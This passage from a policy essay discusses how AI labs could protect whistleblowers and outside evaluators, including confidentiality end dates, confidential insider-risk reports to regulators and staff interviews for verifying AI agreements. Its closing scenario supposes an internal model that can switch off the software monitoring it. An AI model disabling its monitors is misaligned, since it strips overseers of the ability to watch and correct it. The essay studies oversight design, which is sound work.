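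The confirmation rule is defensible, because it keeps rumours out of a public report and lets readers know when the company refused to answer. The rule on contacts is much harder to defend, because an engineer who wants to warn Apollo about her managers risks the company finding out before she has explained the problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators learn from interviews with staff what they are missing, and that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In September Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

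Evaluators also need rules on when they can publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided it has a fixed limit.

A lab could settle most of this with a one-page policy that lists what an evaluator's contact may send without asking, who decides about everything else, and how many days that person has to answer. The policy would also let any employee speak to an evaluator in confidence, though the evaluator would still be barred from publishing secrets. More people would then know sensitive information, but the lab would already have screened them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours, which would legally protect outside evaluators who test models in good faith. These would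 not cover employees who talk to evaluators, so employees would need separate protection.

### End dates for promises of silence

In 1995, President Clinton ordered the automatic declassification of most historically valuable classified records after 25 years. Agencies have released more than a billion pages as a result, though they can still exempt material such as weapon designs. An AI lab could let its staff's confidentiality duties lapse much sooner, because an AI technique can be obsolete within two years. It might allow former employees to discuss staff meetings and management decisions after one year and most research after three.

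Labs have a legal reason to resist confidentiality agreements that expire. Some US courts have held that a company that shares a secret under such an agreement has stopped taking reasonable care of it, and so loses trade-secret protection. A lab can avoid this by giving each departing employee a list of the techniques she must keep secret for as long as they remain trade secrets, with an end date for everything else. The list would itself be sensitive, and a lab might put too much on it. But a former employee with a list can at least dispute an item, whereas one who has promised never to reveal "confidential information" has to guess what that covers for the rest of her life.

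### Reports to regulators and interviews with staff

Two research proposals would let outsiders check a lab without waiting for someone to complain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that labs send regulators a confidential account of their defences against insiders. It would include:

- roughly how many people can query internal models, retrain them or reach the weights;
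- how many can use versions with weakened safety filters;
- how the lab vets people for high-risk jobs, and how many it flagged, where privacy law allows;
- security violations and how the lab responded;
- whether staff have a confidential way to report that someone is trying to coerce them.

The account would stay confidential because a thief could use it as a guide. It would put little burden on the lab and would let a regulator see whether 50 people or 500 can copy a model.

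A low number of flagged employees may only reflect a high threshold for flagging, as with the Defense Department's polygraphs, but the proposal treats it as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough. Regulators would learn more if they also asked how many flags proved mistaken, how many employees won an appeal, and how many flagged employees had recently raised a safety concern. The last figure could help regulators detect retaliation that they couldn't prove from any single case.

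The other proposal comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which examines how countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Three of its six methods rely on chip features or monitoring devices that still need development, but staff interviews could start quickly. Large projects are hard to hide because so many people work on them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini.

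Under this proposal, employees would regularly visit a building near their office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. An employee could read her company's declarations on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither can see, and say whether they matched what she knew. The two sides would agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, and nobody could hand over models, data or code. If inspectors pressed her for trade secrets, she could tell her employer.

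By 7 March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, UN weapons inspectors had asked 38 people there for private interviews, and only ten had agreed to the inspectors' terms. Investigators later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons in question, so the refusals were poor evidence of guilt. People may have been afraid to be seen talking. Compulsory visits of equal length address this problem by hiding who talked.

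Baker and colleagues say they don't know how reliable interviews would be. A government could confine a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what a lab is doing. They say better lie detectors would help but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

### One warning under three designs

A researcher at SenL-5 finds that a model her lab uses internally can switch off the software that monitors it. Her managers leave the result out of their safety report, and she believes they are hiding it. The lab already has two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data, so she can't take the weights. The table shows what happens if her only recourse is an internal panel like the NRC's, a cleared public office, or an evaluator working under terms like those OpenAI agreed to in November.

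| | Internal dissent panel | Cleared public office | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is mistaken, because another team has fixed the flaw | The panel finds the repair and shows her | The office reads the record at the lab and closes the case | The evaluator tests the model or asks the lab, and publishes no accusation |
| She is a spy posing as a whistleblower | She hears the panel's conclusion but sees no new files | She can bring no files, but meets officials worth recruiting | The lab must approve her or hear about the contact |
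| She is right | The warning may stop with the executive who decides | The warning reaches a regulator if the office can demand the record | The warning may stop when the lab hears of the contact, or reach only the board |

All three handle a false alarm well, because someone with access to the records checks them before the public hears anything. That should reassure labs whose main objection to whistleblowing is that an employee may know only some of the facts.

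A spy who can complain to the panel or the office is less of a threat than she seems, because she already knows whatever she could tell them and can pass it to a foreign government without filing a complaint. She might hope that a complaint would protect her from investigation, so the rules should protect the report but not her other conduct. If logs show that she also sent a training method to a stranger, the lab can act on that evidence once someone outside the dispute has checked it.

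The designs differ most when she is right. The internal panel fails if the executives who receive its report are the people hiding the result. The evaluator might confirm the danger, but under Transluce's terms it couldn't publish a finding about an internal model, so the board's committee would have to act. Only the cleared office gets the evidence to someone the lab doesn't employ or oversee, which is a good reason to accept the extra risk of espionage. She should normally try the panel first, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and go straight to the office if the danger is urgent or her managers control the panel.

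Even the office depends on her coming forward. If only four people know about the result and each fears that the lab would quickly identify her, all four may stay silent. Regular visits like those Baker and colleagues propose would give all four a reason to be in the building. But the lab would supply the list of interviewees and could leave them off it, so the office would need to check the list against publications, access logs and other staff's accounts of who works on the model.
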